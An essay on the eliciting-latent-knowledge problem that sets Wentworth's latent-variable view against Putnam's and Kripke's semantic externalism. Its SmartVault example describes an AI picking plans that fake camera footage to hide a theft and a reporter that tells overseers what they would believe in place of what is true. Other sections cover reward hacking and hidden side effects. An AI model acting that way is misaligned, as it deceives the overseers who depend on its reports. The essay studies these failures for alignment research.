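# Do human concepts refer to things in the world or to variables in human models? Semantic externalism and the latent-variable view in eliciting latent knowledge

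## What is being translated, and why does that need a theory of meaning?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. The problem comes from machine learning, but it raises an older one in the philosophy of language. People ask questions using words such as "diamond", "person" and "safe". An AI may represent the world in terms that do not obviously match any of these words, in which case someone has to say what would make its answers correct.

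### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room) that a person couldn't operate them well against a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the vault carried those actions out. People judge from the predicted footage how good the outcome seems. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure checks many action sequences for one whose predicted footage would score well.

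The weakness is that the search selects plans by their footage. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same footage as one that lets a thief take it and hides the theft with a convincing fake or a false camera picture. A person who cannot follow the actions has no reason to prefer the safe plan. More cameras help only until some plan defeats all of them, and Christiano and colleagues dislike the prospect of an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

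They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must have computed that a fake or a doctored image will take the stone's place. So the information exists inside it, and the task is to get an honest answer.

### Bayes nets and latent variables

To reason about where that information sits, Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. A simple net might have two variables, "theft" and "camera image", with an arrow from the first to the second. In this example, a theft happens on one night in ten. On a night without a theft, the camera always shows a diamond. After a theft, it shows an empty pedestal nine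 times in ten, and a diamond the tenth time, because the thief left a fake. If the camera shows a diamond, there are two possible explanations. The probability of a theft followed by that image is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability of no theft and that image is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The probability of a theft, given the image, is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1 per cent. Inference is this kind of reasoning from an observation back to its likely cause. In a large net it takes a great deal of computation, because many combinations of causes may fit what the camera shows.

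"Theft" in this example is a latent variable, meaning one that a model infers to explain observations but never observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI that reads weather reports listing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine affects all three, so the AI can estimate it from them. A variable may be latent for one observer and not for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people who ask the questions.

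Christiano and colleagues picture the human in the same way, as someone who interprets the footage with a simplified network of variables, the human model, in which one variable is the diamond's location. This gives a simple case that a general solution to ELK should handle, although nobody supposes that people or large neural networks literally work this way.

### Two reporters with the same score

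The reporter answers questions. It is a second output on the predictor, shares the predictor's internal computation, and learns from questions that humans have already answered. Those answers have to be right, so the training scenes are easy. A weak AI runs the vault, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in easy scenes will also do so in hard ones.

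Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and answers with what a person would believe on seeing them. In a theft with a perfect fake, the predictor may assign the theft a probability close to 1, because it has tracked every action. The human simulator ignores that estimate, uses the image to arrive at something like the viewer's 1 per cent probability of theft, and answers that the diamond is there.

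| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No |

Humans can label the first two cases reliably. In both, what a person would believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and the training data don't favour either. The reporters would answer the third case differently, but a person labelling it from the footage would write "yes" and so reward the wrong one. Such errors systematically favour the human simulator, which reproduces them, over the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly.

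Cleverer training schemes have not removed the difficulty. The Alignment Research Center ran a prize contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* groups the main ones by the counterexample that defeats them. One group relies on the footage being the same in the first and third rows of the table. A human simulator must answer both alike, so one might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter can also earn that reward, by treating the internal state as a random number and using it to pick a story, true or not, that fits the footage.

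Friedl and colleagues have since proved that if training selects agents only by their behaviour and does not favour any among equally capable ones, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This can happen even if every training label was correct, provided that the evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside the training cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

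ELK is still unsolved, and much of the current work studies models' internal states instead of their answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal states in English and another to rebuild those states from the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, could identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, more accurately from such descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions still include false claims, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the output of such tools often reflects the tool's own knowledge instead of the monitored model's.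 ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who is again its director, gives it roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### When the variables do not match

Friedl and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. It sets aside what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, a difference between the variables an AI uses to model the world and those humans use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) saw this as the main obstacle from the beginning. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

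The standard example involves a mild mismatch between the human's model and the predictor's. The human model has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such variable and instead stores what is at each position (x, y, z) in space. A direct translator can set the human variable with a short procedure. It searches the positions for the diamond, then picks the human's option that covers those coordinates.

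Other mismatches would need far longer procedures. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works in terms of low-level physics and a question about how many people are in the room. Translation may become more complex with each layer between the two descriptions, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields. The human simulator avoids this added complexity because its size depends only on the human model. A training method that rewarded simple reporters in order to favour honesty would therefore favour the simulator once the predictor grew large enough.

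The simplest mismatch to think about is an AI that models the world with completely different physics from ours, though Christiano and colleagues consider this unlikely. An AI might also use abstractions that people lack. For example, it might forecast a society's future from regularities in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messy cases, where a person would not recognise the AI's internal variables as concepts.

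People also can't simply adopt the AI's better model and use it to label the hard cases. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case of robbery. It is much less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one over many years, has committed a robbery, and a reporter would not be judged on its answer to that question.

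The narrow target does not require the AI to teach people new concepts either. In one of their examples, Bob is asked for a random number and picks 7 because tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice. "Chance" is still an acceptable explanation, because nobody had a more detailed one in mind. Bob is then asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris". If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produced that answer, it is clearly wrong to explain it by what he learned in school, because the human model includes a definite account of how people come to give such answers, and that account is false in this case.

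They think this much may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the harder questions about what they want. If it becomes unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

### What does "diamond" pick out?

Restricting the problem to unambiguous questions avoids many puzzles, but it assumes that the words in a question already have meanings that, together with the facts, determine the answer. For example, the procedure that searches the (x, y, z) positions looks easy because "diamond" is already among the things the predictor can record at a position. If the predictor records only which atom is where, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and predicting the footage perfectly does not provide that rule. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no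 precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

Suppose the owner bought the stone in good faith, but it is silicon carbide, a different crystal that looks much the same. Nobody has stolen or tampered with anything, and the predictor models every atom correctly. Is there a diamond on the pedestal? If "diamond" refers to the kind of crystal that people have long mined and traded under that name, whatever a given owner believes about it, the answer is no, and it was no on the day of the purchase. If the word refers to a variable in the owner's model, which contains only a hard, clear, glittering and expensive stone, and nothing outside that model affects the word's meaning, the answer is yes. Both answers are based on the same accurate predictor state, and neither comes from simulating a deceived human. Until someone specifies what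 "diamond" refers to, "the direct translator" could describe a reporter that gives either answer.

Two accounts of meaning give competing answers. The latent-variable view treats human concepts as variables in the models people use to explain what they observe. These variables may correspond to nothing outside the models, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the problem of finding what they do correspond to, in the world or in another model, the pointers problem. Semantic externalism, familiar from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, holds that what a concept refers to depends partly on the world outside the thinker's head, so people can refer to a thing even while they misdescribe it.

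## What does it mean to call human concepts latent variables?

The latent-variable view entered alignment research as a claim about values. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asked what an AI would have to learn to know what a person cares about, and answered that human values are a function of the latent variables in human models. Wentworth thinks the hard part is working out how those variables relate to the world. This is just as hard for someone who only wants a question answered, so the argument depends little on values.

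### Caring about what one cannot see

Wentworth's stand-in for a human is an idealised agent whose model of the world is a Bayes net with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent chooses the action x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[u(X) | do(Xₐ = x)]

Here X is the set of all variables in the agent's model, and Xₐ is the variable for its own action. The utility function u assigns a number to every way the variables could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. E is the expected value, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability under the agent's model. The "do" means that the agent sets Xₐ by acting rather than learning its value by observation.

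The theft example shows why that difference matters. The owner was 90 per cent confident that the diamond was safe, and about 99 per cent confident after seeing a diamond on camera. The owner could guarantee that picture by taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens, but the probability that the diamond is safe would stay at 90 per cent because the photograph doesn't stop thieves. If u is 1 when the diamond is there in the morning and 0 when it isn't, taping up the photograph has an expected utility of 0.9, the same as doing nothing. Hiring a guard who cuts thefts to one night in fifty has an expected utility of 0.98.

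In this example, u depends on the diamond and not on the picture. Wentworth thinks nearly all human values are like that. Light reaches a person's eyes, and the person infers trees, rocks, cars and other people from it. People care about the things they infer and hardly at all about the light. Atoms are latent too, because even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

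They also care about how those things really are. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Wentworth later gave the example of people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a technician takes the plaque off at the last minute, the buyers will never know, but they still won't have got what they paid for. The agent can only maximise E[u(X)], its own estimate of u(X), but it wants u(X) itself to be high.

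An AI that confuses u with a person's estimate of u can do great harm. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures happen to include mass graves, but misses the killing in the others. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Hiding the killings would raise the person's estimate of u without raising u, much as faking the footage does in the SmartVault.

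The problem is that the inputs to u are variables in the agent's own model, and these variables may not correspond to anything outside it. If they don't, it is unclear what the "true" value of u could be. Wentworth even calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. An AI trying to help therefore faces difficulties with either model. If it uses the human model, it also gets that model's bad predictions, and the model may be unable to represent some of the AI's possible actions, just as a premodern farmer's model could not have represented genetic engineering. If it uses its own model, the variables that u takes as inputs may be missing.

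### Variables that nobody computes

The agent does not even compute most of the variables it cares about. With lazy evaluation, a program can represent an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule that generates the items and applying it only when it needs one. Wentworth thinks human models work in a similar way. A person doesn't store an entry for every human being, but has a general idea of what people and their lives are like and fills in the details when a question comes up.

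Someone in London can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. Suppose an agent's utility function u is a sum with one term per person, u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ), and a decision affects only X₃. The other terms are the same whatever the agent does, so it can compare the possible values of u₃ without computing the rest.

This makes it hard to infer someone's concepts from their behaviour. Choices give no evidence about the terms they cannot affect. Wentworth also derived a more general result in the discussion under his post. For each observation o and action a, let u′(o, a) be the expected value of u(X) given o and a. An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices in every situation as one that maximises the expected value of u(X), although u′ takes no latent variables as inputs. In the vault, u′ would be about 0.99 when an uncovered camera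 shows a diamond, 0.9 when a photograph covers the lens, and 0 when the camera shows an empty pedestal. Someone who saw only the owner's choices could not tell whether the owner cared about the diamond or about a particular pattern of pictures and actions.

### The pointers problem, and two ways to take it

To the people whose models contain them, latent variables feel like things in the world that they can learn about. Wentworth compares them to pointers, which in programming are variables that store the address of something instead of the thing itself. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means here.

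The "if any" matters because people have concepts, such as that of a perpetual motion machine, that probably pick out nothing in the world. Wentworth's main example is the happiness of ghosts. He is much more confident that "tree" picks out something. The word points to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the next. An alien with a radically different model could notice that pattern and use it to make correct predictions, whatever humans thought about trees. Wentworth has since tried to describe mathematically which patterns different minds would share, under the name of natural latents, though *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) finds the range of worked examples unsatisfying and their connection to the mathematics too loose.

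Wentworth therefore defends the modest latent-variable view, that human concepts are latent variables of human models and that whether anything in the world corresponds to them is a further question. The strict latent-variable view adds that a concept's role in the human model is all there is to its meaning, so the model also fixes the correct answers. Wentworth's statement that human values "don't necessarily make any sense at all" outside people's models is compatible with the modest view, because "necessarily" allows that some variables, such as the tree, could have counterparts in the world. If he held the strict view, the pointers problem would hardly interest him, since it would be enough to copy the human model faithfully and run it on better evidence, without looking for a variable's counterpart in the world.

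On the strict view, people can still be mistaken. They may have seen too little or reasoned badly from what they saw, and the same model with more evidence or more time would have given a different result. But a human model that has all the evidence and is applied without error cannot give the wrong answer to a question in its own terms. On the modest view it can, when the variable corresponds to something in the world that the model describes badly.

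### Tools and commitments

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) points out that a latent variable can serve as a practical tool or as a commitment that something exists.

A latent variable can make a model simpler. Suppose that five things tend to occur together. Connecting each one directly to all the others takes ten links, while adding a sixth, hidden variable and connecting it to each of the five takes only five. The model with the hidden variable is the better tool if it fits the data at least as well, is shorter to write down and does not take too long to run. Demski suspects that evolution gave the brain similar standards for adding variables.

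Treating the sixth variable as a commitment means believing that it is an extra fact about the world, which could, at least logically, have had a different value while the other five variables stayed the same. One should add such a variable only if it exists, and saving five links is not much evidence that it does.

Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes insomnia, fatigue, low mood and other symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that strengthen one another. Insomnia makes a person tired, tiredness makes it hard to work, and falling behind at work keeps the person awake. Both accounts can fit the same survey of symptoms but imply different effects of treatment. If there is one hidden cause, a sleeping pill will improve sleep but not the other symptoms. If the symptoms cause one another, better sleep should also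 reduce the fatigue, which should make work easier.

Suppose that people couldn't hold the network in their heads but still wanted to be rid of depression, and that an AI understood every link in the network but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to help them better than they can help themselves, but nothing in its model corresponds to what they want to be rid of. It could deceive people into believing that depression was cured, or it could adopt the single-cause model and treat them badly. Wentworth proposes finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that there will always be a good one, and would judge the AI by whether its estimates track the truth as people understand it.

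Depressed people exist and are suffering, but the single cause that the human model places behind their symptoms may not exist. If it doesn't, "depression" could refer to the network of symptoms, to the missing cause, or to nothing. This is a question about meaning, and a complete description of the network would not answer it.

### Does using a latent variable mean believing in it?

Psychologists have their own, older debate about latent variables, because much of what they measure can't be observed directly. They infer intelligence and extraversion, for example, from people's answers to test questions. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) asked whether researchers who use latent variable models must believe that the variables exist. A realist thinks that intelligence exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist regards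 it as a construction of the human mind, and an operationalist thinks it is nothing more than the score on a test.

They reject operationalism because it implies that every test measures a different variable. A test with questions a and b would measure something different from a test with questions b and c, so two different IQ tests could not measure the same ability. Adaptive tests, which give people different questions but place everyone on one scale, would make no sense.

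They argue against constructivism from the possibility of error. Suppose that John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Under the statistical theory behind the test, Jane may still be more intelligent, and the probability of such a mistake can be calculated. But we can be mistaken about who is more intelligent only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. They quote the psychometrician Samuel Messick on the general point: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." Wentworth acknowledges that he relies on the same idea. His account of the hidden genocide works only if there is a real value of u from which the person's estimate can differ.

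Borsboom and colleagues think that Bayesians are even more clearly committed to realism, because a Bayesian assigns probabilities that add up to 1 to a variable's possible values, and so is certain that one of them is the true value. This seems the weakest part of their case. A medieval physician could have assigned such probabilities to a patient's possible levels of black bile, the fluid once thought to cause melancholy. The physician would have been assuming that black bile existed, and the probabilities would be no evidence that it did.

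They set out to show only what users of these models assume, and they acknowledge that a good fit proves little. In one study they cite, people tossed coins, and the researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The data fit a standard model of ability perfectly. They also cite a proof that the statistics normally used cannot distinguish a model with five continuous personality traits from a model with six types of person. They call realism the natural reading of latent variable models, but not the only possible one, and leave it to constructivists to work out another.

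Their distinction between two kinds of model is close to Demski's. In a reflective model, the latent variable produces the measurements. For example, a dominant person tends to agree with "I would make a good military leader". In a formative model, the measurements come first and the variable summarizes them. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and neighbourhood, and it goes up because someone gets a raise. It can help predict health even if it doesn't exist separately from the things it combines. They remark in a footnote that it is an interesting and neglected question which kind of model fits the relation between a mental disorder and its diagnostic criteria.

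A year later, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued for a realist definition of validity, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Hood (2016), in *Disambiguating Latent Variables*, argues that some researchers have reached paradoxical conclusions about cognitive ability because they were unclear about what *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests, stands for. One of his two cases is the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next.

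A latent variable may be real without being present in any individual. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps. The variable in the standard model of intelligence describes differences between people, and they suggest that it belongs to the population and not to each member. An AI that modelled one brain perfectly could therefore find no variable for general intelligence in it and wrongly conclude that the term refers to nothing.

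### Objections to the pointers problem

The most important objection in the comments on Wentworth's post was that he had merged two problems. The critic said that an advanced AI will understand very well what people mean by their words, so we could pick out its variable for happiness by describing happiness to it in English. Getting the AI to care about happiness is a separate problem, which the critic suggested calling the motivation problem. After talking with us, an alien might have the right concept of happiness and agree with us about what the word refers to, but still not care whether humans are happy.

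Wentworth replied that even if the AI contains a matching variable, people must be able to single it out before they can build a training signal around it. He imagined an AI that learns to maximise how often its owner presses a button, and an owner who promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. Even if the AI has an accurate model of what the owner means, it could still hand over a design with side effects that the owner won't notice until after pressing the button. Wentworth sees the pointers problem as specifying what one means precisely enough to use, and treats making an AI follow that specification as a later step.

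The critic was right to separate understanding a concept from caring about it, and language models that handle everyday requests have made the claim about understanding easier to believe. But Wentworth's reply identifies a task between the two. ELK is an example, since the predictor already represents the theft and people still have to get an honest report of the theft.

Other commenters doubted that people care about the true values of their latent variables at all. Perhaps I want my friend to be really happy only because I expect any pretence to break down and care how I will feel when it does. This may describe some friendships, but it does not fit the example of the plaque on the spacecraft, where customers object to being defrauded even though they would never find out.

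A reviewer of the post thought it had left out the fact that people learn. Nobody has one fixed model. A more realistic account gives a person a rough framework and many possible detailed models of the world, each with a rule for translating its states back into the framework. The person's values then apply to whichever detailed model turns out to be right. This partly explains how people can care about things their present models describe badly. But it assumes that every detailed model comes with its translation rule, and explaining what makes such a rule correct is most of the pointers problem.

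Demski and the reviewer also agreed that an AI should adopt the human's standards of evidence as well as their values. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user does not trust that belief, the AI may make plans that the user has good reason to reject, even if it has learned the user's values perfectly. Demski meant the way of forming beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, not the beliefs they happen to have.

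Another critic denied that a person has a single true set of values, or even a single model. Descriptions of a person, on this view, may be like the fractions that approximate pi, such as 22/7 and 355/113, which trade simplicity against accuracy and none of which is the true one. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot into which he has programmed a utility function. At the level of atoms the robot has no goals, and an engineer could describe its circuits in several ways. But the phrase "the utility function I programmed into it" is not ambiguous, because the speaker's own model determines which level of description the phrase belongs to. This is a good answer for the robot, whose programmer knows what he put in, but it is less convincing for humans, because nobody wrote down their variables beforehand.

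### Being wrong about Harry Potter

Wentworth's later work allows for something between a real thing and nothing. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, describe a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, a "squirgle". No squirgle exists, only the video, but a viewer can still recognise it from one scene to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that describing one object is a shorter way to describe all those images. They think a person's values are a thing in the same sense. The evidence for values is the brain's reward signals, and values exist to the extent that one consistent set of them gives a compact description of those signals. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the signals might not compress in this way, in which case the sceptic about values would be right.

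This offers a way around the argument from error. A viewer who overlooks a feathery patch on the squirgle has made a mistake about it, although no squirgle exists. Being wrong seems to require a fixed standard, but that standard need not be a physical object. Constructivists about intelligence could say something similar. The example does not help the strict view much, though, because the viewer is wrong about the feathery patch in virtue of the video, which is outside the viewer's head.

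Their claim is about values, and few people would say the same of diamonds, but Wentworth thinks that many ordinary latent variables lack an exact physical counterpart. In the discussion of the essay, he gives temperature as an example. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature T is a variable that sets how widely the velocities of the atoms spread. Someone who knew every velocity exactly could estimate T from the average energy, with a relative uncertainty of about √(2/n), where n is the number of velocity components, three for each atom. For a hundred atoms that is about 8 per cent. For 10²² atoms it is less than one part in a hundred billion, but it never reaches zero, and in this model the gas has nothing else to measure. Defining temperature as the average energy would remove the uncertainty, but that would be a different variable. A translator that required an exact physical match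 for every human variable would therefore have to reject temperature, just as it would reject a perpetual motion machine.

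## What does semantic externalism say a concept refers to?

Philosophers developed semantic externalism in the 1970s largely by arguing that descriptivism is false. Descriptivism is the view that a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. It corresponds to a natural method for finding the counterpart of a human variable, which is to collect what people believe about the thing and count whatever fits those beliefs best as the counterpart.

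### Descriptivism

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell took a name such as "Aristotle" to be short for a description, for example "the teacher of Alexander the Great". Later descriptivists held that a speaker associates many properties with the name, and that it refers to the one person who has most of them, with the important ones counting for more. If nobody has enough of the properties, or two people fit them equally well, the name refers to nothing. Descriptivists can treat general terms the same way, so that "water" refers to whatever is clear and drinkable, falls as rain and fills the lakes.

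Even descriptivists think the name "Aristotle" refers to a man, not to an idea in the speaker's head. But they think the description in the speaker's head alone determines the conditions something must meet to be the referent.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke distinguished between using a description to give a word's meaning and using it only to fix what the word refers to. Suppose people define a metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. If "one metre" meant "the length of that stick at that moment", the stick could not have been longer than a metre then. But it would have been longer if someone had heated it. The description only picks out a length, and "one metre" is what Kripke calls a rigid term, because it refers to that length even when people discuss situations in which the stick is longer or shorter.

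### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued that two assumptions cannot both be true. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in regardless of what existed outside them. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of.

1. Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours. Its people speak English, and their lakes contain a liquid that they call "water". But this liquid is not H₂O. It has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and in normal conditions it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst.
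2. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs. (People consist largely of water, so the two men cannot match atom for atom, but the argument needs only matching minds.)
3. In Oscar₁'s mouth, "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ. In Oscar₂'s mouth, it is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
4. Two people can therefore be in the same psychological state while their words have different extensions.
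5. So the psychological state does not determine the extension. If meaning does, then meaning is not just a psychological state or, in Putnam's phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

A descriptivist will resist step 3, because in 1750 both liquids fit everything either Oscar believes about water. Putnam's best support for the step is an example about gold. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold available to Archimedes, but modern chemists can show that it is something else. Archimedes would have called it gold. Putnam thinks he would have been wrong and could have come to see this. If Archimedes had watched the metal melt and separate into two different metals, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, without learning any modern theory. He would not have replied that passing the tests was all it took to be gold.

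### Ignorance, error and arthritis

Kripke's argument from ignorance uses examples about real people rather than a second planet. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which does not distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. No description in their heads picks out Feynman alone, yet when they ask where Feynman worked, they are asking about Feynman. Others would describe Einstein as the person who discovered the theory of relativity, and the theory of relativity as Einstein's theory, which is circular.

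The argument from error concerns people who associate a name with a description that fits somebody else. Many people know only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Descriptivism implies that everyone who knows only this about Gödel has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. In one real case, mathematicians named a set of axioms for the natural numbers after Giuseppe Peano, although Richard Dedekind discovered them first. A student who knows Peano only for these axioms does not refer to Dedekind by the name "Peano".

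A descriptivist cannot explain how people refer to Gödel by switching to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the proof", because people can attribute a proof to him only if they can already refer to him.

Tyler Burge's 1979 paper *Individualism and the Mental* describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, but accepts the correction when the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and life history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints that includes the one in his thigh. There he says something true, and the belief he expresses is not about arthritis. The two patients differ only in how the people around them use the word. Burge concludes that the community affects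 what people think as well as what their words mean, so externalism can be a view about concepts.

### How a word gets its referent

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke suggests that names are usually connected to things through a chain of speakers rather than through descriptions. He calls this a better picture, not a full theory. Someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. The name refers to the thing at the start of the chain, even if no one remembers the links. A causal link without the intention isn't enough. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, there is a causal path back to the emperor, but the owner is using the name for the aardvark.

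People can even name something that is still a latent variable, inferred but not observed. Kripke supposes that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had observed it, as the planet that caused certain orbital irregularities. That description fixed the reference, but "Neptune" named the planet itself and did not mean "whatever caused the irregularities". Le Verrier could therefore have said, without contradiction, that Neptune would not have caused the irregularities if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier.

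Putnam also described a "division of linguistic labour", in which speakers rely on experts to settle what some words refer to. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred only to elms, because some people in his linguistic community could tell the difference. People who buy gold rings rely on experts in the same way. Deference to experts cannot explain the original Twin Earth case, because in 1750 no experts knew the difference between the two liquids. There, "water" refers to different things on the two planets because people had been using the word for different liquids.

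### The same-nature rule

The rule behind Putnam's verdict applies to natural kinds. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, describes these as classes, such as gold, lemons and tigers, whose usual features some deeper mechanism holds together or explains. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, wrote the rule for "water" as a formula. For any kind K, it becomes:

*x is a K if and only if x bears the relation same-K to the normal samples of what people around here actually call "K".*

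For water, the relation is being the same liquid. Two things stand in it if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. The rule therefore has three inputs:

- the samples, which are the things that people have called "K";
- the kind of sameness that matters for K;
- the facts about whether x is the same as the samples in that way.

The samples have to be normal because people make mistakes. If someone teaches a child the word "water" by mistakenly pointing at a glass of gin, the word still doesn't refer to gin.

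The word "actually" matters when people ask about possible situations. Suppose the SmartVault's search considers a plan that would leave a piece of glass on the pedestal and persuade everyone to call glass "diamond". If the rule used the samples people would have in that future, the plan would count as keeping a diamond in the vault. Putnam's rule uses the samples people have now, so the glass does not count as a diamond. This is Kripke's rigidity applied to kinds. An AI cannot make an answer true just by choosing a plan that changes how people use the word.

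The samples may not have a common nature. People apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam accepts that both are jade. He also says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. When the samples have too many different structures, whether something belongs to the kind depends on its surface features. Putnam notes that the cases of some diseases have turned out to share only a cluster of symptoms, while those of others, such as tuberculosis, have a common cause.

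Which properties count as important depends on people's interests. Usually they are what a thing is made of and how its parts combine to produce its familiar features. But a person who asks for water may want the chemically pure liquid or be happy with what is in Lake Michigan. Putnam says that context determines whether tiger-like animals on Mars with a silicon-based chemistry would be tigers. This flexibility makes his verdict on Twin Earth harder to defend. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that the verdict needs the claim that kinds have essences, and Putnam later distanced himself from that claim.

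Putnam thought the rule covered most nouns, including words for artefacts such as "pencil", and many verbs and adjectives. He made an exception for words like "hunter", which just means someone who hunts. "Robber" looks like another exception. If it is, a translator could define "robber" in terms of robbing, but would still have to find out what robbing is.

### The perfect fake

In the vault example, the rule gives a way to specify which arrangements of atoms are diamonds, which the predictor's map of atoms lacked. The samples are the stones that people have mined, cut and traded as diamonds. Nearly all of them consist of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a repeating lattice. If having this structure is what makes something the same kind of thing as the samples, then "diamond" refers to things that have it, and did so before anyone had heard of carbon.

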